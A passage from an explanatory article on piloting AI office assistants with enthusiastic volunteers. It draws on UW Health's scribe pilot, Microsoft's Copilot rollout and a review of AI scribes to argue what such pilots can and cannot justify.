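Article 26 doesn't require a pilot or regulate who takes part in one. In the United States, the testing rules in OMB's memorandum cover only federal agencies' high-impact uses. Organisations can mostly choose their own pilot designs for ordinary office assistants.

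### What a pilot of enthusiasts is good for

A random draw, staged rollout and planted errors would be wasteful for a tool that might not work with the organisation's email system. Enthusiasts are a sensible choice to test that because they try more things, tolerate faults and will explain what went wrong, while a reluctant employee may give up after one bad answer and never mention it.

A small pilot can be useful. In its first phase, with 20 clinicians, UW Health found and fixed the template fault, gaps in obtaining patients' consent and inconsistent use of templates before starting the trial. It found the template fault because it combined the pilot with an audit, which is worth doing even when every participant is a volunteer.

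Companies also use early adopters to learn what to teach everyone else. Microsoft's *Our Year with Copilot* describes how the company gave Copilot to its human resources advisers, whose initial response time fell by 26%, and used early adopters' lessons to guide the wider rollout. Microsoft sells Copilot, and the figure alone can't show what the tool would do in other departments, but a group doesn't have to be representative to provide an example of a use that works.

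*Beyond Time Saved*, a review of AI scribes, similarly argues that it may be appropriate for early trials to measure efficiency and satisfaction, to establish that a tool is feasible and that users accept it. But it argues that evaluation has to broaden as organisations expand from pilots to full deployment, because current studies omit matters such as the effect on clinicians' reasoning.

A pilot run with enthusiasts can therefore justify fixing the tool, writing training material, ruling out a use that went badly or paying for a larger trial, but not forecasting time saved across the workforce, cutting staff or reducing human checking.

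A poor result from enthusiasts is usually a good reason to stop, especially if they had plenty of support. The exception is a tool that mainly helps beginners, like the customer-service assistant that did little for the most experienced agents. If skilled volunteers see no benefit from such a tool, the organisation should try it with a few newer staff before abandoning it.
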